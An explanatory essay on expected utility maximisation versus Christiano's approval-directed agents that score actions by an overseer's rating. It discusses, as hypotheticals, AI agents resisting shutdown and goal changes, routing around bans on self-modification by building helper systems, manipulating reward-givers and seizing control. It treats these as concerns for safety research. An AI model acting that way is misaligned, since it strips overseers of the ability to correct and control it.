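# Expected utility maximisation as an organising principle for AI systems, and the alternative of scoring actions

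## Outcomes, actions, policies and the idea of an invariant

Expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing when results are uncertain. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the chooser prefers, and the rule is to take the option with the highest average number, weighted by probability. Economists use the rule to model how people choose, and AI researchers use it to define what a good artificial agent would do. Some theorists go further and treat it as the organising principle of a capable AI system, the one property by which to explain and judge every component, down to the choice of which calculation to run next.

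Researchers have proposed alternatives to that last claim. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed systems that score actions directly, by how highly an overseer would rate them on reflection, and take the action with the highest score. Other researchers expect capable systems to be collections of useful habits with no single principle behind them. The disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions, partly because all sides use the same words.

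### Agents, policies and trajectories

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of methods that train agents by reward, describes an agent and its environment interacting in a loop. The agent has an internal state, which is roughly its memory of what has happened so far. Its *policy* maps that state to an action. The environment responds with an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the loop repeats. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent could encounter, including the many it never will.

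A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one run of the loop. To compare trajectories one needs a score, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the standard one. Each state of the world carries a reward r, and the score of the trajectory, its return, is

r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The return is itself a utility function, one whose outcomes are entire histories.

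In an uncertain world, a policy determines only how likely each trajectory is, so the natural way to compare policies is by expected return. A policy that returns 8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise has an expected return of 2, so it ranks above a policy that always returns 1.9 and below one that always returns 2.1. Murphy puts this criterion under the heading "Maximum expected utility principle".

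Researchers often take the probabilities in the expected-utility average to be the agent's own, but Marklund and colleagues use the designer's. In their account, she may be uncertain about facts about the world, and also about what a full specification of her own preferences would look like, because she has not spent the time needed to write one out. The choice of whose probabilities to use matters a good deal once the designer and the machine disagree about the odds.

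### Three rules for choosing

In the rules below, E[…] stands for the probability-weighted average.

| What gets a score | The rule |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Take the action *a* with the largest E[U(*w*)], where *w* is the world that follows if the system does *a* |
| Actions | Take the action *a* with the largest E[V(*a*)], where V(*a*) is how good the overseer would judge *a* to be, after reflection |
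| Policies | Adopt the policy π with the largest E[U(*h*)], where *h* is the trajectory that π produces |

Christiano words the top two rules almost identically in *Indirect decision theory*. One scores how good he would judge the *world* to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the other how good he would judge the *action* to be. (He writes U′ for the score of an action there, and V in *Abstract approval-direction*.) Both rules average over the system's uncertainty, which is about what will happen under the outcome rule and about what the overseer would conclude under the action rule. The action rule therefore requires the system to predict a verdict that the overseer may never give.

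A system that follows the action rule still has to think about consequences, because it has to predict the verdict of an overseer who will mostly consider what an action leads to. Christiano does not claim otherwise. He hopes to avoid a philosophical commitment. A designer who builds the outcome rule into a machine has to decide now what it means to suppose that the system does *a*, and where the probabilities over worlds come from. With the action rule, the designer can leave both questions to the overseer's reflection.

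The policy rule can use the same U as the outcome rule. If the system's probabilities are right, the two rules also give the same results in ordinary problems, because the best policy is then just a list of the best action for each situation. An example shows how they can differ.

### Deleting a file

Suppose a system that tidies a company's servers finds a file that looks useless. It can delete the file or ask the owner first. Asking has a utility of −1, because it takes the owner's time. Deleting a useless file has a utility of 0, and deleting a file that somebody needed has a utility of −500. The system estimates a 0.1% chance that somebody needs this file. Deleting it therefore has an expected utility of 0.001 × (−500) = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so under the outcome rule the system deletes the file.

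Suppose an engineer checks the logs and finds that somebody turned out to need 1% of the files the system rated this safe. Never asking then gives an average loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5 per file, against 1 for always asking, so always asking is better. The break-even risk is one in 500, or 0.2%, which is above the system's estimate but below the observed rate.

The example does not refute expected utility, because the fault lies in a bad probability and not in the outcome rule. If the system were given its own logs and raised its estimate to 1%, it would ask. But the policy rule offers a way to build in knowledge about the system's reliability that the system itself may lack, or may reason itself out of, when it chooses.

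*Policy Alignment*, an essay, proposes that an AI should do what the human would want by the human's own beliefs. One commenter argued that an AI which knows the winning lottery number should buy the ticket, even if its owner, not knowing this, would object. The essay's author replied that it depends on calibration, meaning whether the AI's stated odds match how often it turns out to be right. An owner who thinks the AI is reliable about lottery tickets will like the general policy of buying, while one who thinks it unreliable has no reason to want the purchase. The commenter's worry remains, though, because an AI that does know the number won't buy the winning ticket if its owner wrongly distrusts it.

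The outcome and policy rules can also recommend different choices when every probability is correct. In a puzzle from the same discussion, a predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it foresees that the agent will take only half the contents, and $10 if it foresees that the agent will take everything. The agent knows how the predictor works. An agent that treats the contents as settled takes everything, because that is more than half whatever the amount, and gets $10. An agent whose policy is to take half gets $500. Such cases are rare for agents that delete files, but they are one reason decision theorists care whether an agent chooses an act or a policy.

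Under the action rule, a system can decide whether to delete the file or ask first without estimating risk. An overseer may rate deleting the file without asking low whatever the consequences, say 0.2 compared with 0.9 for asking, because she thinks the decision belongs to the file's owner. The system predicts those ratings and asks because asking has the higher one.

The overseer can also rate badly. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If she always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, the agent drives across, since crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. The same thing happens with the file if the overseer knows whether anyone needs it and gives all-or-nothing ratings. Deletion then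 has an expected rating of 0.999 by the system's estimate and 0.99 by its track record. The system deletes the file either way, and it would do so even if the loss from a wrong deletion were five million instead of 500.

To fix this, Christiano suggests that the overseer rate actions by what was best given what the agent knew, or let the ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are, or probably both. The second option brings utilities over outcomes back in through the ratings, so the top two rows of the table differ less than they appear to.

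### What a utility function can be about

So far "outcome" has meant the state of the world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that classifies agents by what they value, draws a boundary between agent and environment ("Cartesian" after Descartes, who separated mind from matter). A utility function can then assign numbers to four kinds of thing: states of the environment, the agent's observations, its actions, and its internal states.

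The paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI that values only the number of paperclips in the universe, has a utility function over environment states. A "virtual reality bot" that wants to build itself a perfect simulated world values observations, as does a game-playing agent that values seeing a high score. A "twitch bot" values an action, twitching, and the essay groups it with deontologists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong in themselves. A "happiness bot" values an internal state. Mixtures are common. For example, a person may want the best consequences overall and still refuse to do certain things to get them.

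These differences would matter a great deal in a system that deletes files. With utility over environment states, the system does well when the files people need still exist. With utility over observations, it does well when it receives no complaints, so a broken complaints form would work as well as careful deletion. With utility over internal states, it would be enough for the system to be confident that all is well. With utility over actions, the system could do well simply by asking before it deletes.

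If actions can have utility, then V is also a utility function, and a system that follows the action rule is "maximising expected utility" in a loose sense. The dispute is substantive only if "maximising expected utility" means maximising the expected utility of outcomes, with actions valued for what they bring about.

An agent's behaviour alone seldom reveals which sort of utility function it has. One can describe any agent as a list of what it does given each observation and internal state, and many different utility functions will produce the same list. In the essay's example, Alice values the real world and refuses to enter a flawless simulation. Everything she does also fits a clumsier description, in which she values only her observations and intensely dislikes the observation of entering the simulation.

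Behaviour can sometimes rule out a type of utility function. If the whole environment is one switch and an agent always flips it, the agent cannot simply prefer the switch in one position, because it would then leave the switch in that position. Mostly, however, the essay treats the type of utility function as a fact about what the agent represents and computes, so identifying it requires examining the agent's internal workings.

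### From one chess move to a whole life

Even when we evaluate outcomes, we must decide how far ahead to look. In *Act based agents*, Christiano considers a machine choosing a chess move and lists preferences its user might state. The user might say that castling looks best, or that he wants to avoid losing the bishop, win the game, have people respect his research team, or live a fulfilling life. In the other direction, the user might also have preferences about particular steps in the thinking that produces moves.

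He places his hopes in systems near the narrow end, which serve their user's short-term wishes, because even a very rough model of human beings is enough to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. But he admits he cannot say what the key difference is. Many things change together along the series, including how easily a machine could learn the preference and how much harm a mistake in it would do.

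*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives a less favourable reading, in which every agent in the series reasons about consequences and only the length of its foresight varies. Short foresight would then be poor protection, because such an agent would still take over the world if it could do so quickly enough. The two readings differ on what it means to like a move. The worry about takeover applies if liking castling is a goal with a very short horizon, but much less if it is a judgement on the move and the machine has no further aim in acting on it.

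### What a designer keeps true

Programmers use the word *invariant* for a property that stays true while other things change. In one common way of sorting a list, the items already handled stay in order at every step, and the programmer checks each line of code against this property. For an AI system, an invariant is a property that a designer keeps true of the system, or that stays true as the system learns and changes.

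The idea of an invariant enters this debate because the two designs can be very hard to tell apart in their details. As Christiano points out in *Approval directed agents*, neither involves any thought about goals or approval at the lowest level. A program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. If it first had to calculate whether its overseer would approve, that calculation would also move data between registers, and each of those moves would need its own check, without end. One level up are *heuristics*, rules that usually help and do not themselves mention a final goal. Christiano expects the two designs to share many of these, perhaps most, because he very often decides what he wants a function to do next by asking what he wants the end result to be. The difference that remains, he writes, is in how designers think about the whole system and "what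 invariants we try to maintain as we design it".

Both designs for the file-deleter might include a heuristic to ask before deleting anything that someone edited in the past week, and the two systems would run the same code until someone had a reason to edit it. Suppose the interruptions turn out to do more harm than losing the files would. A designer who maintains the outcome rule would remove the heuristic, while one who maintains the action rule would check whether the overseer, knowing those figures, would still give a low rating to deleting recently edited files without asking, and would keep the heuristic if so.

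An invariant must also cover the system's *internal decisions*, such as which calculation to run next. *Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to extend the action rule to these decisions. The system could make every internal decision to improve the rating of its final action, or each internal decision could have its own rating, so that the system runs a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it. Christiano prefers separate ratings where they are feasible, but concedes that crude ones may reduce to the first method.

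He also leaves a larger doubt unresolved. He writes in *Indirect decision theory* that maximising expected utility over worlds might turn out to be a really useful invariant to organise a system around, and that if so, it is not clear that maximising a score over actions could replace it.

### Forecast, advice or description

"Capable AI systems maximise expected utility" can be three different claims, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

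As a forecast, expected utility maximisation is a claim about what capable systems will be like, whatever anyone intends. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* relies on a similar forecast, that many training procedures will produce systems that explicitly search for ways to reach a goal. Experiments on trained systems and arguments about what training rewards can both count for or against such forecasts.

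As advice, the principle of expected utility maximisation concerns what designers should aim at, and it should be judged by whether systems built on it are useful, safe and open to analysis. Christiano's proposal is advice too. A forecast of what capable systems will be like matters to it only indirectly, because his advice might be hard to follow if the internal structure of those systems turned out to favour goal-directed agents.

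As a description, expected utility maximisation requires only that someone can write down a utility function that fits the behaviour, which is easy to do. We can describe a thermostat as wanting to observe a certain temperature or, equally well, as wanting to be in a certain internal state. Neither description helps us build a better thermostat or predict what a more intelligent one would do.

It is easy to move from one of these three claims to another without justification. Coherence arguments, which hold that an agent violating certain rules of choice will lose something it values for nothing, can be used to support all three, but not equally well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds a similar unjustified step in common training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. These methods rely on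 the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and then optimise that function to get aligned behaviour. A function can summarise people's past choices decently and still be a bad thing to maximise, because a powerful optimiser will look for situations in which nobody has yet made a choice.

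## The case for expected utility maximisation as the organising principle

Much of the case for this view comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their best-known argument is that capable machines will end up maximising expected utility whatever their builders intend. This is a forecast, so it doesn't establish how machines should be designed. The case also includes arguments about what makes a system trustworthy and how a machine should spend its computing time, and a claim that systems tend to preserve their goals.

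### Capable agents stop wasting what they value

An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, and a family of theorems connects avoiding that kind of loss with maximising expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers what would push a real agent towards that standard. Competition between firms and between species provides some of the pressure, because each competitor profits from the others' mistakes, but it only punishes mistakes that somebody is already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code can also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and it has a reason to remove any that are worth the resources needed to fix them. According to Omohundro, the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

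Omohundro thought neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms would all come under the same pressure, regardless of their starting architecture. But in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he wrote that such tendencies will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that whatever makes an agent capable, whether training, selection or programmers fixing bugs, will tend to remove behaviour that is plainly worse than some easily available alternative. This argument doesn't depend on a machine rewriting itself. Programmers who see their system spend $150 on taxis and end up where it started will fix it, even if they have never heard of a coherence theorem.

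He concludes that people will be unable to predict any particular large inconsistency in the agent's behaviour, because the agent can remove any inconsistency simple enough for a person to foresee. This is weaker than the claim that the agent maximises expected utility, and he settles for it because perfect consistency takes too much computation. For example, suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. But an agent that considers A alone may miss the lemma and give A a low probability, then give "A and B" a higher one because the question mentions the lemma.

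Yudkowsky also lists ways the forecast could fail. Some kind of optimisation might produce a capable agent but overlook one kind of inconsistency, although the agent would then have to tolerate that inconsistency in itself. There might be a better, undiscovered theory of choice. Or builders might run fixed, known algorithms with a lot of computing power, and somehow prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or creating other agents. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński treat such a system as an exception, because they expect the practical routes to powerful AI to involve strong, general optimisation, and powerful agents to optimise themselves. Even so, the Arbital article warns against making a safety plan depend on the forecast without a fallback.

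The philosopher Adam Bales restates the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, crediting both men. In his version, the argument concludes that advanced AI will behave *as if* maximising expected utility. A system can do that without any part of it calculating a utility. So even a correct forecast of the system's behaviour would not by itself explain its parts, as an organising principle is supposed to do.

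### A reason for every part

MIRI's agent foundations research produced an argument that does concern the parts. The researchers studied idealised models of advanced agents, hoping to become less confused about them. By 2017 this had put them in a long-running disagreement with Christiano, who wanted to find ways to align the messy systems that training produces, while they wanted to understand intelligence well enough to build a system on principles, as one can build a reasoner on probability theory.

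Minimax, an idealised algorithm for playing games, is an example of what they were looking for. The program considers each of its possible moves, assumes that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose one move leads to positions worth 3 or 9 to the program, depending on the reply, and another leads to positions worth 5 or 6. Minimax picks the second move because its worst case is 5, compared with 3 for the first.

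Each component of such a program has a clear role in the algorithm. One lists the legal moves, one scores positions, and one sets how far ahead to look. If the program plays the move with a worst case of 3, an engineer knows that something has gone wrong, probably in the scores or the search. The engineer can also follow the program's reasoning, because a person could think through the game in the same way. This holds even if the program is playing for somebody else's benefit, since a person asked to help aliens win would go through the same steps.

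An idealised algorithm for general intelligence would let a designer explain the behaviour of a whole AI. The designer could say that the system asked a certain question, or ran a certain calculation, because an ideal reasoner with the same aims would have done so. Without the algorithm, the designer needs some other reason to trust the system in untested situations, and the MIRI researchers found it hard to imagine what that reason would be.

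They also thought that mainstream AI research tends to hide confusions. For instance, a team might train a neural network to predict accurately which mathematical statements are true. The team would still not know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved, because any answer the network had learned would be encoded in its weights.

Much of this research started from expected utility. The researchers took an ideal agent with a utility function and consistent probabilities, and looked for ways to relax the ideal until it fitted a real machine. This led them to several unsolved problems. One is what it means for an agent to suppose that it takes an action it will not take. Another is how a reasoner can learn about a world that it is part of. A third is how a utility function keeps its meaning when the agent changes its mind about what the world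 is made of.

Christiano doubted that anyone needed to solve these problems to make AI safe. Humans may not have a utility function or a settled decision theory, so a machine that serves their short-term wishes might not need them either. He also suspected that good reasoning is like biology, with a few large principles and many messy details. The history of AI gives this some support, since attempts to formalise human thinking have often worked less well than systems that learn. Safe designs also have to compete with unsafe ones. Christiano therefore preferred to take whatever technique works best and look for a way to direct it, or find out exactly why that is impossible.

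The two camps were closer on how reasoning extends to questions without quick feedback. Astronomers make good predictions about galaxies that nobody can visit, so some simple rules of reasoning must carry over. But a blind search for good reasoners might find ones that follow those rules but also have aims of their own. Christiano mostly accepted this worry and favoured studying idealised agents to deal with it.

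The design argument is a good argument for having an account of this kind, but a less convincing one for expected utility in particular. Minimax explains a game-playing program's behaviour because somebody wrote the program to run minimax. Nobody writes the algorithm inside a large neural network, so an ideal reasoner's behaviour explains the network's only if the network happens to do something similar.

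### Deciding what to compute

A program that looks several moves ahead makes most of its decisions internally, before it plays a move. It has to choose which position to examine next and when to stop searching and play. If expected utility can guide these choices as well as the choice of move, a designer can apply one standard to all of them.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea, which treats a calculation as an action with costs and benefits. The *value of computation* is

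E[value of the best action after thinking] − value of the best action now − cost of thinking

Suppose the best action a system knows of is worth 10. An alternative might be worth 20 with probability 0.25 or 4 with probability 0.75, so its expected value is 8, and without further thought the system should ignore it. Thinking would reveal the alternative's true value but reduce the value of the outcome by 1. A quarter of the time, the system would find that the alternative is worth 20 and switch to it. Otherwise it would stay with the action worth 10. Before subtracting the 1, the expected value after thinking is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5, which is 2.5 more than acting at once. The net gain is therefore 1.5, so the system should think.

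The gain comes entirely from the chance that thinking will change the decision. If the alternative were worth 9 at most, the system would learn something by thinking about it, but would still choose the same action and end up 1 worse off.

But this calculation also takes time, because the system has to estimate the probabilities and do the arithmetic before it knows that thinking is worthwhile. If the resulting loss is 0.6, the system should first check whether the calculation is worth that loss, and the check causes a further loss. A system that insisted on justifying every calculation beforehand would never start. Christiano makes a parallel point about approval, that a program cannot seek it for every movement of data.

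*Bounded optimality* is the usual answer. The designer stops asking each decision to justify itself and asks which whole program does best on the machine available:

choose the program *p*, among those the machine can run, with the largest E[U(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history that results from running *p*, including any time spent computing. This is the policy rule restricted to policies that a real machine can carry out in time. The designer or the training process does the maximising once, and the program then runs without repeating it.

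Suppose half of the system's problems are like the one above, and in the other half thinking lowers utility by 1 and never changes the choice. We could then compare four programs as follows.

| Program | When thinking helps | When it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never think | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always think | 11.5 | 9 | 10.25 |
| Work out each time, at a cost of 0.6, whether to think | 10.9 | 9.4 | 10.15 |
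| Follow a free rule of thumb that is right nine times in ten | 11.35 | 9.9 | 10.625 |

The rule of thumb does better, even though it calculates no expected utility and is wrong a tenth of the time. A defender of expected utility can therefore accept that a capable system will be full of heuristics, and say that expected utility determines which heuristics it should have. But this makes the principle more modest, because it now applies to the choice of program, and many steps inside the program will not maximise anything. Finding the best program can also be very hard, and requires knowing what mix of problems the system will meet.

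A single standard also makes it possible to trade resources between the parts of a system. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. Hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. If the hospital pays for the transplant and then can't afford the training, it could have saved more lives with the same money. Once no reallocation of the budget would save more lives, the hospital's choices fit a single price per life (setting aside purchases too large for the budget), even if the administrator would be unwilling to state it.

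A machine's processor time is also limited. The file-tidying system might have one component that frees up space and another that handles complaints. If each does well by its own measure, the first may keep deleting files that the second keeps restoring, wasting processor time. Omohundro says in his talk that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each locally rational. A shared utility function makes both components trade free space against lost files at the same rate. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro goes further and claims that self-improvement causes systems to allocate physical and computational resources by one universal principle.

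Under Christiano's preferred scheme, each internal decision has its own approval rating. Nothing guarantees that ratings in different parts of the system will imply the same rate of trade-off, so the overseer would have to keep them consistent herself. This is probably the most practical reason to think expected utility could be the useful invariant he suspects it might be.

### Goals that preserve themselves

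An invariant is of little use if the system discards it while learning. Omohundro argues that a utility function over outcomes has an advantage here because an agent will usually protect it. The agent uses its present utility function to compare possible futures, including those in which it has different goals. In his example, an arsonist could persuade an agent that loves books to want to burn them. The agent would then burn books with all of its present skill, which is a terrible outcome by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This property of surviving the agent's examination and revision of itself is called *reflective stability*.

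Omohundro adds that such an agent will want to state its goals explicitly. In its first version, the goals may be only implicit in an algorithm, but if later versions are also going to modify themselves, they will need a clear statement of what to preserve. The agent also has to settle conflicts between its goals. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide how much each game matters before it can decide which one a modification should favour.

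Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored in the machine. An agent might have the odd goal of maximising the time during which its stored utility function reads zero, and so should overwrite the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a real desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its opponent, because a threat is more credible from someone who would enjoy carrying it out. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting.

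An expected utility maximiser has a reason to preserve its utility function, which removes some of the designer's maintenance work if the function is right but also makes a wrong function harder to correct. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off, and it would also resist a programmer who tried to change its goal. If the designer had defined that goal as a high number in the register that counts its wins, the robot would stop playing chess and increase the number directly, and it would have the same reason to preserve that goal.

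Omohundro doubts that a designer could solve this by adding a dislike of certain actions. A system that dislikes changing its own code might build a second system to do the forbidden computation, or write an interpreter and change the programs that run on it. The argument is persuasive for a system that also has a strong goal the changes would serve, because the dislike is then one more obstacle to get around. It doesn't show that a system that chooses actions only by their ratings would look for workarounds.

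An agent can also keep its goal while changing the rule it uses to pursue it. If the agent that loses out in the puzzle of the predictor and the box could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would become an agent that takes half. It would still want money as before, but it would follow something like the policy rule instead of choosing act by act. So reflective stability supports having a utility function over outcomes better than it supports choosing by the outcome rule.

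### Ngo and Yudkowsky on how much the abstraction explains

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on these ideas in online conversations in 2021. They mostly talked about *consequentialism*, Yudkowsky's word for any process that finds actions leading to a particular kind of result, whether or not it involves conscious planning. Both thought an AI with a large amount of it would be dangerous. They disagreed about how much we can infer from the concept about systems that are only somewhat more capable than people.

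In the first of the published transcripts, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss whether an AI could become superb at science or mathematics with few aims about the world. Ngo thought so. He cited GPT-3, a language model that could do some reasoning and showed little sign of pursuing anything. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a great many shallow patterns, and that harder problems call for deeper patterns which carry over from one task to another. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars. Nobody has to show it a blue car for it to be able to drive one. (GPT-3 is weaker evidence for Ngo now than it was then, because developers have since trained its successors to carry out long tasks as well as to predict text.)

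Ngo asked where in an animal the consequentialism is, given that the visual cortex recognises objects without searching for a result. Yudkowsky agreed about the visual cortex but said that a cat as a whole does search, in a simple way, because it catches a mouse even when the mouse runs somewhere new. When a hunt fails, small adjustments happen throughout the brain, and over time the adjusted parts come to work towards the same end, so no single part has to contain the search.

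Yudkowsky used arithmetic to explain how a mind can conform to a standard that it never computes. If each step in a chain of reasoning about numbers correctly follows local rules, the conclusion is true of every number, even though nobody has checked them all. He thinks utility is related to good decisions in a similar way. As training stops an agent from trading at a loss, its parts come to fit together, and this fit imperfectly reflects a structure that no bounded agent could calculate in full.

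Ngo and Yudkowsky also argued about rules for actions. Ngo suggested that a trained mind might have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour in a complicated world, and that a rulebook that produced the same behaviour would need unmanageably many entries. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the discussion, commented that people like others to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to reason about and trust, and that they willingly accept some loss of competence in return. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one against a fixed rulebook, but it is weaker against Christiano's action rule, because an overseer judging a particular case can think about its complications herself.

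Ngo then described a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes out a plan. Such a system reasons about consequences but doesn't choose its output to bring anything about, and Ngo thought this difference was important. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build one. He didn't think the difference was fundamental, because someone could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation and get a dangerous plan from the same system.

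Ngo's wider complaint was that Yudkowsky relied too much on one very abstract idea, and had done so before. Yudkowsky had earlier put great weight on AI becoming far more capable by repeatedly improving itself, but deep learning then brought large gains without this. In the second transcript, Ngo said this showed that even powerful abstractions get messy when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been about self-improving systems and might still be right about them, but that progress had come by another route. In the same way, a start-up that fails because it can't hire programmers hasn't learned anything about serving a million users. Ngo answered that anyone who forecasts the future with such an argument is also assuming that nothing else will make it irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people should learn to state that assumption explicitly.

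Ngo also asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said such predictions are rare because the theory mostly predicts what people already know, namely that they want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and act on both. As an example, he said the theory predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops him making it. He also cited the Apollo programme, in which humans went to the moon although evolution had shaped them for life on the savanna.

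None of this satisfied Ngo. He argued that clever people have often badly misjudged how well a theory fits facts they already have, and that successful new predictions are the best protection against this. Yudkowsky had said that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Ngo thought this made the theory's failure to predict anything new about either more serious. Yudkowsky replied that people who decline to reason from two examples still make forecasts, using theories they don't state. He added that he was much less confident than he would be in a law of thermodynamics.

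He made one prediction about AI. If developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, he expects it to give weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures, and to multiply the two, at least roughly, when dividing resources between competing plans. This claim about the inside of a trained system could turn out to be false, so it is better evidence of what the theory commits him to than the Apollo programme is.

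In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that being asked how expected utility theory is wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money flows, but that may be only a metaphor, and Ngo wanted some sign that Yudkowsky's use of "utility" outside simple artificial problems was more than a metaphor. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating a piece of mathematics as if it were a theory like Newton's theory of gravity. He said that nobody expects calculus to make predictions by itself, and that the proper question is how we know that the thing we are studying is close to the abstraction.

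Yudkowsky is right about the question, but it leaves his side with more to prove. Astronomers could test Newton's equations by measuring how the planets moved. Testing the claim that trained networks are close to expected utility maximisers likewise requires measuring trained networks. The success of human beings can't replace those measurements, because training and evolution may build capable minds in different ways.

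## The case for choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

A machine that protects its utility function will do so whether the function is right or wrong. A designer who isn't sure which utility function to specify therefore has a reason to want a machine with no fixed goal of that kind. Christiano first described such a machine in 2014. He argues that it would do most of what people want from a goal-directed machine while requiring its designer to get fewer things right in advance.

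### Predicting a rating

An agent that follows the action rule has to estimate V(*a*), the overseer's considered rating of an action *a*, because it can't look that rating up. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose a customer has complained, and the agent can either reply at once or draft a reply and show it to the overseer. It thinks she is equally likely to rate an immediate reply 0.9 or 0.3, which gives an expected rating of 0.6. It is sure that she would rate drafting 0.8, so it writes the draft.

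How the agent gets these estimates depends on the tools its builders have. In the easiest case that *Approval directed agents* considers, they have a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each action, the agent queries this system about how the overseer would rate the action from 0 to 1 if she understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Builders who wanted a wiser overseer would only need to describe one in the query.

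If the system could handle only precise mathematical statements, somebody would have to define the overseer and her reflection as an algorithm. Christiano has tried to write such definitions but is hesitant about them. He is also less comfortable with an agent that has to learn what "approval" means from examples. He wouldn't use that agent where the stakes were high, but he still prefers it to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its future reward. AIXI has a reason to manipulate whoever enters the rewards, while his agent only predicts what the overseer would say about the present action.

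### Two boxes and a diamond

Rating whole futures would take an extreme amount of reflection. The future may last billions of years and contain societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To judge it well, a person might have to become much wiser and settle every open question about what is valuable. Rating an action is easier. According to *Abstract approval-direction*, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more.

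Christiano illustrates this with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Enough thought would reveal which one, but the system has to choose before then. Suppose its evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in A. A system that wants the diamond picks A, and so does a system that follows the action rule if the overseer has the same evidence and at least as long to think, because she would favour A too. Even if she could think for long enough to be certain, the system would expect a 70% chance of her choosing A, so it would still pick A.

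The system can choose badly when the overseer knows less than it does. If she has missed some of the evidence and thinks B more likely, the system will predict this and pick B, even though it estimates that doing so will find the diamond only 30% of the time.

### Crossing the bridge

The overseer's extra knowledge does no harm in the diamond case, because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. When one mistake is much worse than the other, the result depends on how she rates actions. In the bridge example, if she rates the better action 1 and the other 0, the agent crosses despite a 1% risk of collapse, because crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01.

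Now suppose she gives 10 for a safe crossing, −10,000 for a collapse and 0 for a detour. The expected rating of crossing becomes

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90.1

and the agent takes the detour. With these ratings it will cross only if it puts the risk below about 0.1%. The overseer doesn't need large numbers for this. On a scale from 0 to 1, she could express the same preferences by giving 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse.

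Christiano's other remedy is to rate actions by what was best given what the agent knew, which doesn't require a scale of disasters. But the overseer then has to understand what the agent was thinking and which possibilities it considered.

Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes require the agent to consult her in person, even when it already predicts her answer correctly. The agent can't tell by itself when its prediction is wrong, and this requirement makes it consult her in those cases too.

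### An overseer who can keep up

Under the action rule, an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. A chess program built this way plays the moves its overseer would think good, which may not be the best ones. If it finds a winning sacrifice, it won't play the move if she would reject it as a blunder even after reflection.

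The agent predicts how the overseer would rate each action in a hypothetical situation where she can have far more time than any real decision would justify, along with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. If it predicted a busy person's first impression instead, it would be rather useless. The overseer can also rate small steps. In chess, she might judge which line of play the program should examine next, and the choice of move would follow from those judgments. If an agent makes billions of small decisions a second and each one reflects careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than she is.

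The overseer can also become more capable over time. A simple agent could advise her on how to define a better overseer, help her while she rates, or act as the overseer of a more powerful successor. This works only if each overseer recognises real improvements and approves of them. Christiano later developed the idea into *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which people make better judgements with the help of AI systems, and a new system learns to reproduce those judgements. The new system then becomes the helper, and the process repeats.

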